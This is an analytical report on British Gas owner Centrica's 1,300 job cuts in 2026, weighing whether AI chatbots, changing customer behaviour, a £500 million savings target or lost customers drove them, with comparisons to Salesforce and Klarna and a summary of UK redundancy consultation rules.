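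If these counts are comparable with Benioff's from September, human agents handled about 1.5 million enquiries in the first six or seven months and about 500,000 in the next nine. The fall is so steep that the two sets of counts may well cover different things.

Salesforce had other jobs for the support staff who moved, and said it was adding thousands of roles in sales and professional services. A support engineer who knows the product can plausibly learn to sell it, and Salesforce interviewed one who had moved from technical support to contract renewals. An energy supplier has fewer such jobs to offer a billing adviser.

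### Klarna's return to hiring people

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, introduced an AI assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. A month later it announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* carried the announcement, which also said customers now finished in under two minutes instead of 11 and repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%.

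Klarna's estimate that its assistant did the work of 700 people is less reliable than it looks. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours a month for each of 700 people, nearly four times a full-time job. Klarna's human agents may have handled several chats at once, and the 11 minutes may have included waiting. Some customers may also have started chats only because they didn't have to wait for a person. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Big Technology that the assistant was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, the work of about 800 people. The estimated number of people had risen while the number of tasks had apparently fallen, perhaps because an errand is not the same as a chat.

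In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna's cost-cutting had gone too far. He said it had led to "lower quality" and that customers should always be able to reach a person (Fortune, 2025). The hiring that followed was very modest, although many outlets took his remarks as the end of Klarna's experiment with AI. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) described a pilot with two people, who could log in and work remotely in what Siemiatkowski called "an Uber type of setup". He hoped that such workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna was using through outside contractors.

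Siemiatkowski later told Big Technology that the headlines were wrong, and the figures support him on this. Klarna was bringing some difficult conversations back from contractors and giving more of the simple ones to AI. The trade news site CX Dive (2025) reported that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and that Klarna said it had saved $60 million.

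However, Siemiatkowski's admission about quality is hard to reconcile with Klarna's claim that customer satisfaction never dropped. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off people who knew the business well. An average satisfaction score can hide such problems. If nine in ten customers have a simple question and get a quick answer, their ratings will outweigh that of the tenth, who has a disputed debt and can't get anyone to look at it.

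Despite the savings, Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose 19%, from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025. The number of active users rose by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. The cost per transaction had already dropped from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, according to CX Dive (2025).

Klarna was gaining customers, so it could use much of the staff time its AI saved to serve them. Centrica's customer numbers fell slightly in the first half of 2026, so a similar saving would leave it with more staff than it needed.

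Klarna (2026) nevertheless reported that its own headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022 while revenue had doubled. The headcount figure covers the whole company, including engineers and marketing staff, and presumably leaves out the contractors' agents, so it does not measure how many customer service jobs AI has replaced. Fortune (2026) reported that Siemiatkowski expects the number of employees to fall from 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% leave each year. That would take a net loss of about 10% a year for four years, so Klarna could still replace around half of the people who leave.

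### What customers say they want and what they choose

More than two-thirds of people prefer to speak to a human agent, according to PwC research cited in McGill University's *Despite rise of chatbots, people still prefer human customer services* (2025). But Salesforce told the BBC that 94% of customers choose an AI agent when they have the option.

These results are compatible, because the same person could easily say in a survey that they prefer a human and still choose a chatbot on a help page. When asked what they like in general, most people will probably imagine a serious problem or remember the last chatbot that misunderstood them. A customer who wants to know how to reset a password at 11pm can get help from the AI immediately.

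Salesforce also has different customers from British Gas. They are businesses, and many of the people who ask for help are office workers with technical questions about software. These workers are likely to be more comfortable with a chatbot than the general public, and much more so than an elderly customer whose heating has stopped working.

As with Centrica's 90% figure, customers who start with the AI may still need a member of staff. If 94 of 100 customers start with it and it resolves 63% of their problems, the rate Salesforce reports for its help site, about 35 will still have an unresolved problem. Including the six who wanted a person from the start, about 41 may need a member of staff.

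Data on customers' choices also depends on the options the company gives them. The BBC's reporter asked a chatbot run by Evri, a British parcel company, about a missing package. It showed him a photograph of the parcel at the wrong front door and gave him no way to continue. In Evri's data, he might appear as a customer who needed no more help after using the chatbot. Evri said its data confirmed that the vast majority of people got the answers they needed. Its chatbot followed fixed rules and did not use generative AI, but a generative AI chatbot can also leave a customer with no way to continue.

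Another reason the 94% is weak evidence is that Salesforce sells the product and gave no details of the choice, such as how long customers would have waited for a person. The PwC figure is a better guide to what people would want if both options were equally quick, though it doesn't measure how many would wait for a person.

Salesforce and Klarna both report that customers rate AI about as highly as human agents. These scores don't show that the two perform equally well, because the AI handles the questions it can answer and people get the rest. Human agents who score the same on harder problems may well be doing a better job. To compare them properly, a company would have to assign similar questions to AI and human agents at random.

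### Forecasts and who makes them

Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice to companies buying technology, predicts that AI will resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human help by 2029. If common issues make up half of all contacts, AI would resolve 40% of the total, and the remaining contacts would be the ones that take longest. K Krithivasan, the chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services, went further, saying that there may soon be "minimal need" for call centres in Asia. His company sells technology services, so it could gain from the change he predicts.

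The sellers are investing as if demand will grow. In June 2026 Salesforce (2026) agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly Intercom, which makes an AI agent that answers customers by phone, email and chat. Fisher reported that Agentforce had passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by May 2026. These sums show that companies are buying AI agents, but not that the agents work as well as advertised.

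The BBC reported Gartner's finding that 85% of customer service leaders were exploring, testing or using AI chatbots. That figure includes companies that had not yet tried one. Only 20% of such projects were fully meeting expectations. Gartner analyst Emily Potosky also warned that AI, which she called "a very expensive technology", will not necessarily cost less than human agents.

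## What the cuts cost and save

Centrica has not published how much it expects to save by removing the 1,300 posts, though O'Brien said at its July presentation that losing 1,300 colleagues "takes cost out naturally". A rough estimate is £30 million to £60 million a year, depending mostly on how many of the posts are offshore. That is about a tenth of what Centrica wants the whole programme to save.

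### The £500 million target

O'Shea told investors in July 2025 that Centrica was "accelerating" its transformation plans and that "hundreds of millions of pounds of value" were at stake, according to Centrica's transcript. Over the next few months the company merged management structures and cut about 5% of the posts in its central functions, mostly duplicates. In February 2026 it set a target of £500 million in underlying savings by 2030, with operating costs staying flat in cash terms. By then it had identified about half of the savings.

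Centrica did not specify whether the £500 million was a yearly saving or a total for the whole period, but the figures given at Centrica's February presentation settle it. Operating costs were just under £2 billion a year, excluding bad debt and depreciation. O'Brien said that 3% inflation would add £300 million a year by 2030, and O'Shea expected growth to add "a couple of hundred million". In billions of pounds, the sum for 2030 is roughly

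2.0 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 2.0

The £500 million is the yearly saving Centrica aims to reach by 2030, since costs that year can be flat only if they are £500 million lower than they would otherwise have been. Saving £100 million in each of five years would also total £500 million, but it would leave costs in 2030 at about £2.4 billion.

The programme should cost about £600 million, with £400 million in running costs and £200 million in capital. A yearly saving of £500 million would cover that in a little over 14 months once it reached the full rate, though reaching that rate could take until 2030. If the £500 million were a cumulative total, Centrica would spend more than it saved.

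Inflation and growth will use up the £500 million Centrica aims to save, so the savings will not raise profit by that amount. They are meant to keep higher costs from absorbing extra income. Centrica wants adjusted EBITDA, its main profit measure (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, with certain items left out), to rise from £1.4 billion in 2025 to £2 billion in 2030, and earnings per share to double. The programme matters most to Retail, where Centrica aims to raise earnings from £574 million to about £800 million. Much of the remaining growth depends on better results from energy trading, new infrastructure, and keeping old nuclear power stations open.

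At the February presentation Mark Freshney, an analyst at the bank UBS, said that the benefits of Centrica's earlier efficiency plans seemed to have gone back to customers, and asked whether shareholders would gain from this one. O'Shea answered that costs had risen under the old plans. "I don't care how many people work for us, I care what we pay," he said, recalling that in his first presentation as chief executive he had to show that Centrica was removing 15,000 people while its wage bill had gone up.

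### What Centrica has spent so far

Centrica spent £92 million on the programme between January and June 2026. O'Brien put the comparable figure for a year earlier at £30 million to £40 million. He gave only a rough breakdown of the 2026 spending, so the amounts below are approximate.

| Spending, January to June 2026 | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Capital investment | £20 million |
| Redundancy and "efficiencies" | £23 million |
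| Technology, within running costs | £23 million |
| Other initiatives, within running costs | £23 million |

Many companies report restructuring costs as "exceptional items", outside their headline profit. Centrica includes them in its ordinary results. O'Shea said in February that managers who can charge costs as exceptional treat them as "free money". Centrica's approach makes its profits look worse in the years when it spends most. London South East (2026), a financial news site, reported that JPMorgan analysts had warned that the programme's costs and a weaker outlook for energy trading could lead to lower profit forecasts. Centrica's shares were heading for their biggest one-day fall since July 2024.

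### An estimate of the saving

Centrica has not published the cost of the posts it is removing, so this report uses an assumed cost of £35,000 to £45,000 a year per post, including salary, employer's national insurance, pension and equipment.

1,300 × £35,000 = £45.5 million

1,300 × £45,000 = £58.5 million

Divided among about 7.5 million households, that is £6 to £8 each a year, or between 50p and 65p a month.

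The estimate is too high if many of the posts are offshore, because Centrica saves only what it pays the contractor for those posts. The number of offshore posts is unknown. The next table uses an assumed £15,000 a year for each offshore post and the same £35,000 to £45,000 for the others.

| Offshore posts (assumed) | Yearly saving | Saving per household |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £46–59 million | £6.10–£7.80 |
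| 200 | £42–53 million | £5.50–£7.00 |
| 400 | £38–47 million | £5.00–£6.20 |
| 600 | £34–41 million | £4.50–£5.40 |
| 800 | £30–35 million | £3.90–£4.60 |

Every 100 offshore posts lower the saving by £2 million to £3 million. Empty posts lower it too, because cutting them takes nothing off the current wage bill. Centrica will also have to pay for the software that takes over some of the work. However, a finance or IT specialist in group support could easily cost more than £45,000, which would raise the saving.

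In February O'Shea said that central functions alone could save "well over a hundred million pounds a year". Even if all 800 posts being cut outside customer operations were in group support and cost £65,000 each, removing them would save only £52 million. Centrica must therefore be counting on other savings in those departments, which could include further job cuts.

The cost of redundancies looks low next to these savings. The £23 million for redundancy and efficiencies in the first half equals about five or six months of the saving if no posts are offshore, and about nine months if 800 are. But in July, much of the redundancy bill was probably still to come. A report carried by Euronext, the stock exchange operator, said that some of the cuts had been completed, which implies that others had not. Even if the final bill were double the first-half figure, Centrica would recover it in about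 9 to 18 months.

However, that comparison makes the cuts look better than they are because it leaves out the cost of technology. If Centrica can manage with fewer advisers only because it has improved its app and billing system, the comparison should include part of what those systems cost. Centrica hasn't published enough information to work out how much.

### Whether customers or shareholders benefit

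Ofgem's price cap limits what suppliers can charge customers on standard tariffs, and it includes an allowance for suppliers' costs. If Ofgem lowers that allowance as suppliers become cheaper to run, these customers get the saving; otherwise, the supplier can keep it.

O'Shea accepted in February that Ofgem might lower the price cap to reflect the savings. He argued that Centrica would still benefit, because a lower cap would put more pressure on rivals with higher costs, and some of their customers might end up with British Gas. He also said that most competitors were losing money on household supply.

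A household would hardly notice a saving of £6 to £8 on its annual bill, but the amount is large compared with what Centrica earns from each household. Centrica reported an adjusted operating profit of £163 million for UK household energy supply in 2025, or about £22 per customer. If Centrica kept the whole saving and all of it came from this business, that profit would rise by roughly 30%. Neither is likely, partly because some of the group support posts serve other parts of the company.

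### The 3% fall in operating costs

Centrica's results release lists a 3% reduction in operating costs among the things the company had already achieved in the first half of 2026, and O'Brien told analysts that costs "were down" by that amount on a year earlier. AJ Bell's report on the results is therefore wrong to say that the job cuts "will reduce" operating costs by 3%.

The 1,300 cuts can have contributed very little to the 3 per cent saving in half-year operating costs, which amounts to nearly £30 million. Centrica announced the first 500 cuts in June, and its half-year accounts end on 30 June. Even if all 500 people had left on 1 June, and each had cost £45,000 a year, the saving by the end of the month would have been less than £2 million.

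Earlier staff reductions are a better explanation. Centrica's own workforce fell from 22,509 to 21,881 during 2025, and at £40,000 each those 628 people would have cost about £13 million over six months. The company also sold some businesses, which may have reduced costs further. O'Brien said the figure included spending on the transformation programme, which had risen sharply, so the underlying reduction was probably larger than 3%.

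AJ Bell's mistake is easy to miss because the number is plausible. Saving £46 million to £59 million would reduce Centrica's yearly operating costs by between 2% and 3%, so the job cuts may eventually produce a second fall of about the same size.

### The half-year results

Centrica's adjusted EBITDA fell from £900 million in the first half of 2025 to £737 million in the first half of 2026. Most of the job cuts are likely to fall in a division that did not cause the drop.

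| Adjusted EBITDA | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | £338 million | £346 million |
| Optimisation | £93 million | £87 million |
| Infrastructure | £505 million | £355 million |
| Adjustments, including staff profit share | −£36 million | −£51 million |
| Total | £900 million | £737 million |

Infrastructure accounts for £150 million of the £163 million fall. More than £100 million of that was profit Centrica no longer received because it had sold gas fields belonging to its subsidiary Spirit Energy. Breakdowns at production sites and lower prices for nuclear power also reduced profits.

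Pre-tax profit under standard accounting rules moved the opposite way, from a loss of £43 million a year earlier to a profit of £672 million. This figure includes changes in the value of energy contracts that Centrica has not yet fulfilled, which can swing by hundreds of millions of pounds without much change in the business. Adjusted EBITDA is the better guide here, although Centrica itself decides what to exclude from it.

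Retail's small increase hides a large rise in bad debt, money a company does not expect to collect from its customers. The charge for UK household energy rose from £159 million to £216 million, from 3% of revenue to 4%. That £57 million increase in six months is about what the 1,300 job cuts would save in a full year at the top of the estimate. Bad debt is also excluded from the operating costs that Centrica has promised to keep flat.

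In May, Centrica (2026) told shareholders to expect Retail's profit for the year to be towards the lower end of its £500 million to £800 million range, partly because household debts were difficult to collect. By July, British Gas households owed about £2 billion, even after the company had deducted what it expected to lose. The biggest problem was debt more than 360 days old.

Part of this is an industry problem. O'Shea said that household energy debt across all suppliers would reach £7 billion by the end of 2026, up from £1.8 billion three or four years earlier. But British Gas has also done worse than its rivals. Its share of the industry's bad debt rose from 23% to 34% when other suppliers resumed fitting prepayment meters without customers' consent and British Gas did not. O'Shea doubted that this was a coincidence. He said the company could collect more debt without resuming the practice,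 but did not rule it out.

Suppliers recover bad debt over time through the price cap, so customers who pay their bills cover much of the cost of those who don't. The cap allows for typical losses, and a supplier with above-average bad debt has to bear the excess. This gives Centrica a reason to be careful about which jobs it cuts. If customers in arrears found it harder to reach someone who could agree a repayment plan, bad debt could rise, and an increase of about an eighth in the bad debt charge could cancel the saving from the 1,300 posts.

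Investors seem to have been more concerned about energy trading. Centrica's shares fell 3.3% on the morning of the results. *Centrica (HY Results)*, an analysis from the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, attributed the fall to the weak outlook for Optimisation.

### Profits, dividends and household debt

Fuel poverty campaigners have long objected to energy companies making large profits and paying dividends while households are in debt. Centrica raised its interim dividend by 9%, from 1.83p to 2p a share, in the same six months that its bad debt charge for households rose by 36%. It was also planning to cut hundreds of staff whom customers in debt might need to speak to.

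The dividend increase is small. Centrica has roughly 4.4 billion shares, judging by what it paid to buy back a quarter of them, so the interim dividend costs about £90 million and the increase about £7 million. Total payments to shareholders are set to fall sharply. They came to £1,064 million in 2025, including £827 million of share buybacks, but Centrica finished those buybacks in January 2026 and has paused further ones.

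Most of the group's profit also comes from outside UK household energy supply, which contributed £224 million of its £1,417 million adjusted EBITDA in 2025, or about 16%. Campaigners could fairly reply that households pay for Centrica's other businesses too, because their bills reflect the price of gas and electricity from its fields and power stations.

O'Shea argues that the money is better spent on investment. Centrica expects to invest about £1.1 billion in 2026, including about £370 million on the Severn gas-fired power station and further sums on the Sizewell C nuclear plant and smart meters. He told investors in July that UK electricity demand would rise by 40% by the middle of the next decade, and that the country needed power stations that could run when wind and solar output was low. The company spent £570 million more cash than it brought in during the first half, so it isn't hoarding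 its profits. But the investment does little for customers who can't pay this winter's bills. O'Shea was comparing it with share buybacks, and he favoured it because he expected it to create more value for shareholders.

O'Shea wants a social tariff for customers who can't afford their bills, with eligibility based on government data on income and benefits. In his most extreme example, a household that can afford nothing gets a bill for zero and a better-off household with the same usage pays double. Suppliers could then pursue people who choose not to pay without also chasing those who can't. Many campaigners also want a social tariff, but in O'Shea's version other customers would fund it rather than Centrica's shareholders.

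## Whether AI caused the cuts

Centrica had promised investors £500 million of savings before it announced the first of the 1,300 job cuts. It also had slightly fewer customers than at the end of 2025. But it publicly attributed the cuts mainly to a change in how customers get in touch, while the GMB blamed chatbots. These two explanations are hard to separate, because a customer who asks a chatbot instead of phoning fits both.

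### What Centrica and the GMB said

O'Shea spoke more freely about AI a year before the cuts than on the day he confirmed them. In July 2025 he told investors that Centrica had moved its data to the cloud and could now "embrace the latest advances in AI and technology", according to Centrica's transcript. He said the company was speeding up its transformation programme because of the value of this in extra sales and lower costs, and that it could "fundamentally rebase our cost base". Harry Wyburd, an analyst at BNP Paribas Exane, asked whether AI was what had changed in the previous six months. "AI is part of it," O'Shea replied, then talked about strong operations and his own impatience.

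When Centrica announced about 500 job cuts in June 2026, it insisted that AI had nothing to do with them and said that fewer people were calling, according to CXM's paraphrase.

On 23 July Centrica confirmed the other 800 job cuts and published its half-year report. In a passage that AGCC quoted, Centrica described a "technology-led transformation programme" to lower operating costs and deal with the causes of customer contact, "supported by the targeted deployment of artificial intelligence tools". CXM saw this as a shift, in that customer behaviour explained the 500 cuts from June but AI may have played a part in the 800 from July.

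That reading is doubtful, because the passage describes the whole programme and does not mention the 800 posts. O'Shea also made his best-known denial after Centrica had confirmed the 800, and he did not limit it to the June cuts. According to Reuters, he told reporters that day that "AI isn't driving these particular job reductions" and that they were "mainly due to changing customer behaviour".

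His wording still does not rule out a role for AI. "Mainly" allows for other causes, "these particular" allows for future cuts driven by AI, and AI could have contributed to the current cuts without driving them. Centrica's results summary gave investors two reasons for its more efficient operations, the "transformation programme and changing customer behaviour", directly above the line on the 1,300 role reductions. In the remarks reporters quoted, O'Shea mentioned only changing customer behaviour.

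Brumpton-Childs of the GMB accused British Gas of taking human jobs and "giving them to chatbots". CXM quoted her in July but did not date the statement. She offered no evidence about what the chatbots do, but said the staff were "massively overworked". If they are, a 20% fall in contact per customer has not given advisers spare time, perhaps because the remaining contacts take longer or because the team had already shrunk. Either would weaken Centrica's case that it no longer needs the posts.

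### Headlines about customers preferring AI

Some coverage credited O'Shea with a much bolder claim. AInauten News' *‘Customers prefer AI chatbots,’ says British Gas owner* (2026), an aggregator's copy of a news story, has the phrase about chatbots in quotation marks. The summary under the headline attributes to the company the claim that most households would rather speak to an AI chatbot than to its staff.

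In the remarks that Reuters, CXM and AGCC quoted, O'Shea spoke of customers starting with digital channels but did not mention a preference for AI. The headline's phrase reads like a summary of that remark. He may have said more to other reporters, but it is unsafe to treat the phrase as his words.

The IBTimes UK headline *British Gas Owner's AI Drive Leaves 1,300 Call Centre Workers Without Jobs* (2026) went further and presented as fact the GMB's view that AI caused the cuts. In the caption under the article's main picture, however, O'Shea attributes the fall in phone support to customers' shift to digital channels, "not AI".

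### What would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation implies something different about which jobs go and when.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers moved to self-service | Contact falls most for tasks the app can do, with or without a chatbot | Cuts in departments that never dealt with customers |
| AI did the work | A count of enquiries or tasks that AI completed, and a fall in staff work after its introduction | Contact falls just as fast among customers who have no access to the AI |
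| A cost target came first | Managers fixed the savings before they knew how far contact would fall | Managers spare posts wherever the workload holds up |
| Fewer customers | Staff numbers fall in line with customer numbers | Staff numbers fall much faster than customer numbers |

The loss of customers is the easiest explanation to test. British Gas had 7.5 million household customers at the end of 2025 and 7.45 million six months later, according to Eastern Eye, a fall of about 0.7%. Centrica is cutting its customer operations workforce by about 14%. That percentage is consistent with a workforce of between 3,600 and 9,300 people, so a cut in proportion to the lost customers would remove only 24 to 62 posts.

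The fall in customer numbers so far is too small to explain much of the job cuts. Customer losses could matter more by the end of the cuts, which will take two years. At the same pace, British Gas would lose 200,000 customers over that time, or 2.7%, which is about a fifth of the planned percentage reduction in staff. But Centrica has not forecast such a loss, and O'Shea presented the fall so far as the result of putting profit margins ahead of customer numbers.

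### Changed behaviour and AI

The fall in contact per customer is good evidence for O'Shea's explanation where advisers are concerned, whether they work for Centrica or an offshore contractor. It cannot explain the cuts in group support functions, which never took customers' calls.

"Changing customer behaviour" also leaves out Centrica's own efforts, over several years, to reduce contact. "We have to reduce the need to contact us," O'Shea told investors on the morning of the July announcement, according to Centrica. A year earlier, he had said that Centrica was ahead of most companies in adopting "leading-edge technology" to handle customers' problems, and the first benefit he listed was "Fewer incoming contacts". He did not specify how much of that technology was AI, but he was crediting it with a fall in contact that he attributed to customers in 2026.

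Both accounts can be true, since people use an app more when it works better. The chatbot complicates the comparison because CXM lists it as a digital channel, alongside the app, the website and WhatsApp. A customer's move from the phone to the chatbot therefore fits both O'Shea's explanation and the GMB's.

AI's apparent role in the cuts depends heavily on how one counts, as an invented example shows. Suppose advisers used to answer 100 billing questions a day and now answer 80. Of the other 20, eight no longer arise because the bills are correct, seven are answered in the app without AI, and five go to the chatbot. O'Shea could attribute nearly all of the drop to customers getting in touch less, while the GMB could point to the five questions that now go to the chatbot.

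AI's contribution to the fall is the share of the 20 questions that would come back to advisers if Centrica switched its AI off. Perhaps two of the five chatbot users would find the answer on a help page, and the other three would ring. But AI may also have spotted the faulty meter readings behind three of the eight bills that are now right, and those customers would ring too. AI would then be responsible for six of the 20, or 30% of the fall, even though only five customers used the chatbot.

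Centrica could get a fair estimate of how many calls the chatbot prevents by hiding it from a random tenth of its app users for a month and comparing their call rate with that of other users. The company may have run such a test, but it has not published one.

O'Brien's comments to analysts in July offer O'Shea some support. He gave technology spending as an example of investment that, unlike the role reductions, would take a couple of years to pay off. If the savings from new technology are mostly still to come, the AI Centrica is buying now can hardly be the main reason it cut jobs in June. That AI could still be a reason for cuts in 2027 or 2028, within the same two-year plan, and AI the company installed earlier could already be saving work.

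AI might also take over some tasks in group support, but the public evidence for this is even weaker. In July O'Shea praised a platform that the energy trading arm had built partly to automate back-office tasks, calling it a "massive efficiency gain". He did not describe the automation as AI or connect it with the role reductions. The platform shows that Centrica automates work outside customer service, but not that automation has replaced anyone in its central departments.

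### The savings target

Cost-cutting could explain the loss of every kind of post, including advisers, offshore contractors and head-office staff, whereas customer-service AI would directly explain only the loss of those who answer customers.

The order of events also fits a cost-saving plan. In July 2025, O'Shea talked of resetting the cost base and promised investors targets for the following February. Centrica set the £500 million savings target in February 2026 and announced the first cuts that June. O'Brien then reported the 1,300 role reductions to investors as part of the transformation programme, in the same passage as the savings target.

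But the savings target alone doesn't explain which jobs Centrica cut. The company could have sought the same money from suppliers' contracts, offices or software, and presumably it is looking there too. The fall in customer contact helps explain why customer operations was an attractive place to cut, because Centrica could remove jobs there with less risk of long queues. Without the target, it might have kept some of those advisers and answered the phone faster.

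A dated internal plan would be stronger evidence. If it showed that managers settled on about 1,300 job cuts before they knew that contact would fall by 20%, the target would be the main cause. O'Shea's account would be much more credible for the adviser posts if managers had calculated that number from call forecasts. Centrica has not published a document showing either. Managers may also have done both, negotiating the total from a savings figure set by senior managers and a forecast made by the teams below them.

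### Oldbury and the earlier cuts

Centrica gave customers' move online as a reason for cutting call centre jobs long before it had a chatbot that could write its own replies. In April 2016, more than six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Centrica announced that it would close a British Gas call centre in Oldbury, in the West Midlands, and cut 684 jobs. The company said customers increasingly preferred online contact, according to Eurofound's *Centrica, Internal restructuring in United Kingdom* (2015), an entry in an EU agency's database of large job cuts that the agency later updated. Three other call centres were to stay open.

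So O'Shea did not invent the explanation to distract from AI, and a company can close a whole call centre without generative AI. The 2016 case is weaker evidence about 2026, partly because the explanation was incomplete even then.

Oldbury was part of a plan to cut 6,000 UK jobs and create 2,000 others, which dated from July 2015, nine months before Centrica named the site. Centrica was also losing customers. The day before the news about Oldbury, Bdaily's *British Gas owner to cut 3000 jobs following huge decline in customers* (2016) reported that about 224,000 had left in three months, or 1.5% of residential accounts. British Gas lost less than a quarter as many in the first six months of 2026.

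Bdaily's headline suggests that the lost customers led to the 3,000 cuts planned for 2016. The losses may have added to the pressure, but those customers left between January and March, after Centrica had announced its 2015 plan. Then, as now, there were three possible explanations: customers going online, a cost programme, and fewer customers. Centrica emphasised the first when it closed Oldbury. A company could cite customers' habits as a reason for almost any call centre closure in the past 20 years, and it would usually be partly true.

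The Oldbury precedent can also be used to argue against O'Shea. Customers had been moving online for at least a decade by 2025, and presumably the simplest enquiries went first. British Gas Energy still received more than 18 million contacts in 2024. A further drop of 20% in a single year is fast for a shift that had been under way for so long, which suggests that something else changed. AI is one possible cause, but the new billing platform and the end of the disruption from moving customers onto it may well have mattered more.

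Centrica's other job cuts before ChatGPT were much larger than those of 2026. In *GMB condemns 4,000 job cuts at Centrica*, Stuart Fegan, a national officer of the GMB union, blamed a plan to cut 4,000 posts by 2020, on top of 5,000 lost since July 2015, on the strategy of Iain Conn, then Centrica's chief executive. In February 2020, GMB (2020) objected to more than 100 job losses in Yorkshire under the same plan. It blamed them on a "cost driven exercise" and the company's intention to move call centre work to offshore providers.

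In June 2020, under O'Shea, Centrica proposed cutting another 5,000 jobs, nearly a fifth of its workforce of 27,000. According to Eurofound's *Centrica, Internal restructuring in United Kingdom* (2020), about half were in leadership, management and corporate services, and the cuts were meant to reach a £2 billion savings target a year early. This is the closest precedent for the group support cuts of 2026. Centrica removed far more posts of that kind in the earlier round, and AI played no part in the decision.

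This history makes it more likely that Centrica would have cut jobs in 2026 even without AI, though AI may still have made the cuts larger or brought them forward. The GMB union was "optimistic" about the future of customer-facing jobs in 2015, according to Eurofound, but it blamed offshoring in 2020 and chatbots in 2026. Centrica may now be cutting some of the offshore jobs that the union opposed creating.

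### Why employers' explanations are unreliable

Employers have reason to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, because investors would rather hear that AI is replacing staff than that the company hired too many people or that sales are poor. Critics call this exaggeration "AI washing". A company that sells AI, such as Salesforce, gains even more, because the claim also advertises its product.

A household energy supplier has more to lose from saying that AI caused job cuts. Many of its customers dislike chatbots, its staff belong to a union that will repeat any admission, and politicians and a regulator watch how it treats people who struggle to pay. Attributing the cuts to customers' choices is safer because the company then doesn't have to defend replacing advisers with software.

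O'Shea's emphasis varied with his audience. On the morning of 23 July he told investors that growing demand for power was "an opportunity to harness AI to become much more efficient". After the results he told reporters that AI wasn't driving the job cuts. The statements are compatible, because the first was about the future and the second was about the present cuts. But investors and newspaper readers could have formed quite different ideas of AI's role at Centrica from what he said that day.

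The GMB also has an interest in blaming AI. A claim that chatbots are taking its members' jobs attracts more attention than a complaint about a savings programme, and if AI is the cause, the union can ask for a say in how Centrica introduces it. The claim may still be true, but the union's interest is a reason to want figures that support it.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that tracks announced job cuts, found that employers cited AI for about 55,000 of roughly 1.2 million cuts in 2025, or less than 5%. The count relies on the reasons employers give, so it includes any cuts falsely attributed to AI and leaves out cuts by employers that don't mention AI. A similar count for Britain would probably omit all 1,300 of Centrica's posts because of O'Shea's denial.

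Surveys suggest that many companies use AI without cutting jobs because of it. In September 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported that about 40% of service firms in its region used AI, while only 1% had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, covered almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, and more than 80% reported that it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years.

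Centrica's use of AI is therefore poor evidence by itself that anyone there lost a job to AI. But these surveys cover all kinds of businesses, and call centres are among the first places where one would expect AI to replace work. The executives also answered before the latest models came out, and they had some of the same reasons as O'Shea to slant their answers.

Much of AI's effect on employment may also occur without layoffs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records to follow workers in jobs that AI could affect, including customer service. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Employers can produce this pattern by hiring fewer beginners,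 without announcing any job cuts. But the study measured which occupations AI could affect, not which employers were using it, so other causes could account for part of the fall.

Centrica is also leaving some posts unfilled as people go, which makes it harder to tell who lost a job and why. An adviser who leaves for a better job in 2027 has not lost a job to a chatbot, even if a chatbot is the reason British Gas never advertises the vacancy.

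### What the evidence supports

The GMB's charge goes too far if it means that AI has taken over the work of all 1,300 posts, because there is no public evidence that AI is doing the work of the group support staff. O'Shea's denial is plausible if he meant that AI was not the largest cause, but it would be misleading if he meant that AI played no part. He gave falling customer contact as the reason for the cuts, and Centrica's half-year report says that AI tools support its efforts to reduce that contact.

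Centrica says it is cutting about 500 of its own customer operations posts, and some offshore ones, because customers are contacting it less. AI probably helped to reduce that contact, but Centrica has not disclosed by how much, and the effect could be small.

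## How the jobs are removed and what workers and unions can do

Centrica plans to remove some of the 1,300 posts through redundancy and others through natural attrition, which means not replacing people who choose to leave, according to CXM and Eastern Eye. Neither gives the split. When Centrica planned to cut 6,000 UK jobs in 2015, it expected about half to go through redundancy, according to Eurofound. If the same share applied to the 500 customer operations posts, there would be about 250 redundancies.

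Centrica can leave a post empty without asking anyone, but to dismiss someone it has to follow a legal procedure, which takes months for large numbers of people.

### Proposal and notice to government

An employer that proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must hold collective consultation, which means talks with staff representatives. An establishment is usually a single workplace, such as a call centre. The UK government's *Factsheet* on collective redundancy gives the minimum consultation periods.

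| Redundancies proposed at one establishment within 90 days | Minimum time from start of consultation to first dismissal |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | No collective consultation required |
| 20 to 99 | 30 days |
| 100 or more | 45 days |

The employer must also notify the government within the same time limits, using form HR1. Failing to do so may be a criminal offence and could lead to an unlimited fine. About 3,900 employers in Great Britain filed one of these forms in the year to November 2025.

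These periods help to explain which posts had gone by 23 July, when the Reuters report carried by Euronext described some of the cuts as completed. If Centrica opened consultation on 1 June, the earliest date for a June announcement, the 45 days for any site losing 100 or more people ended on 16 July. That left a week for dismissals at those sites before the report, and most staff would still have had notice to work. The completed cuts were therefore probably empty posts, voluntary departures, offshore roles, or redundancies from an earlier consultation.

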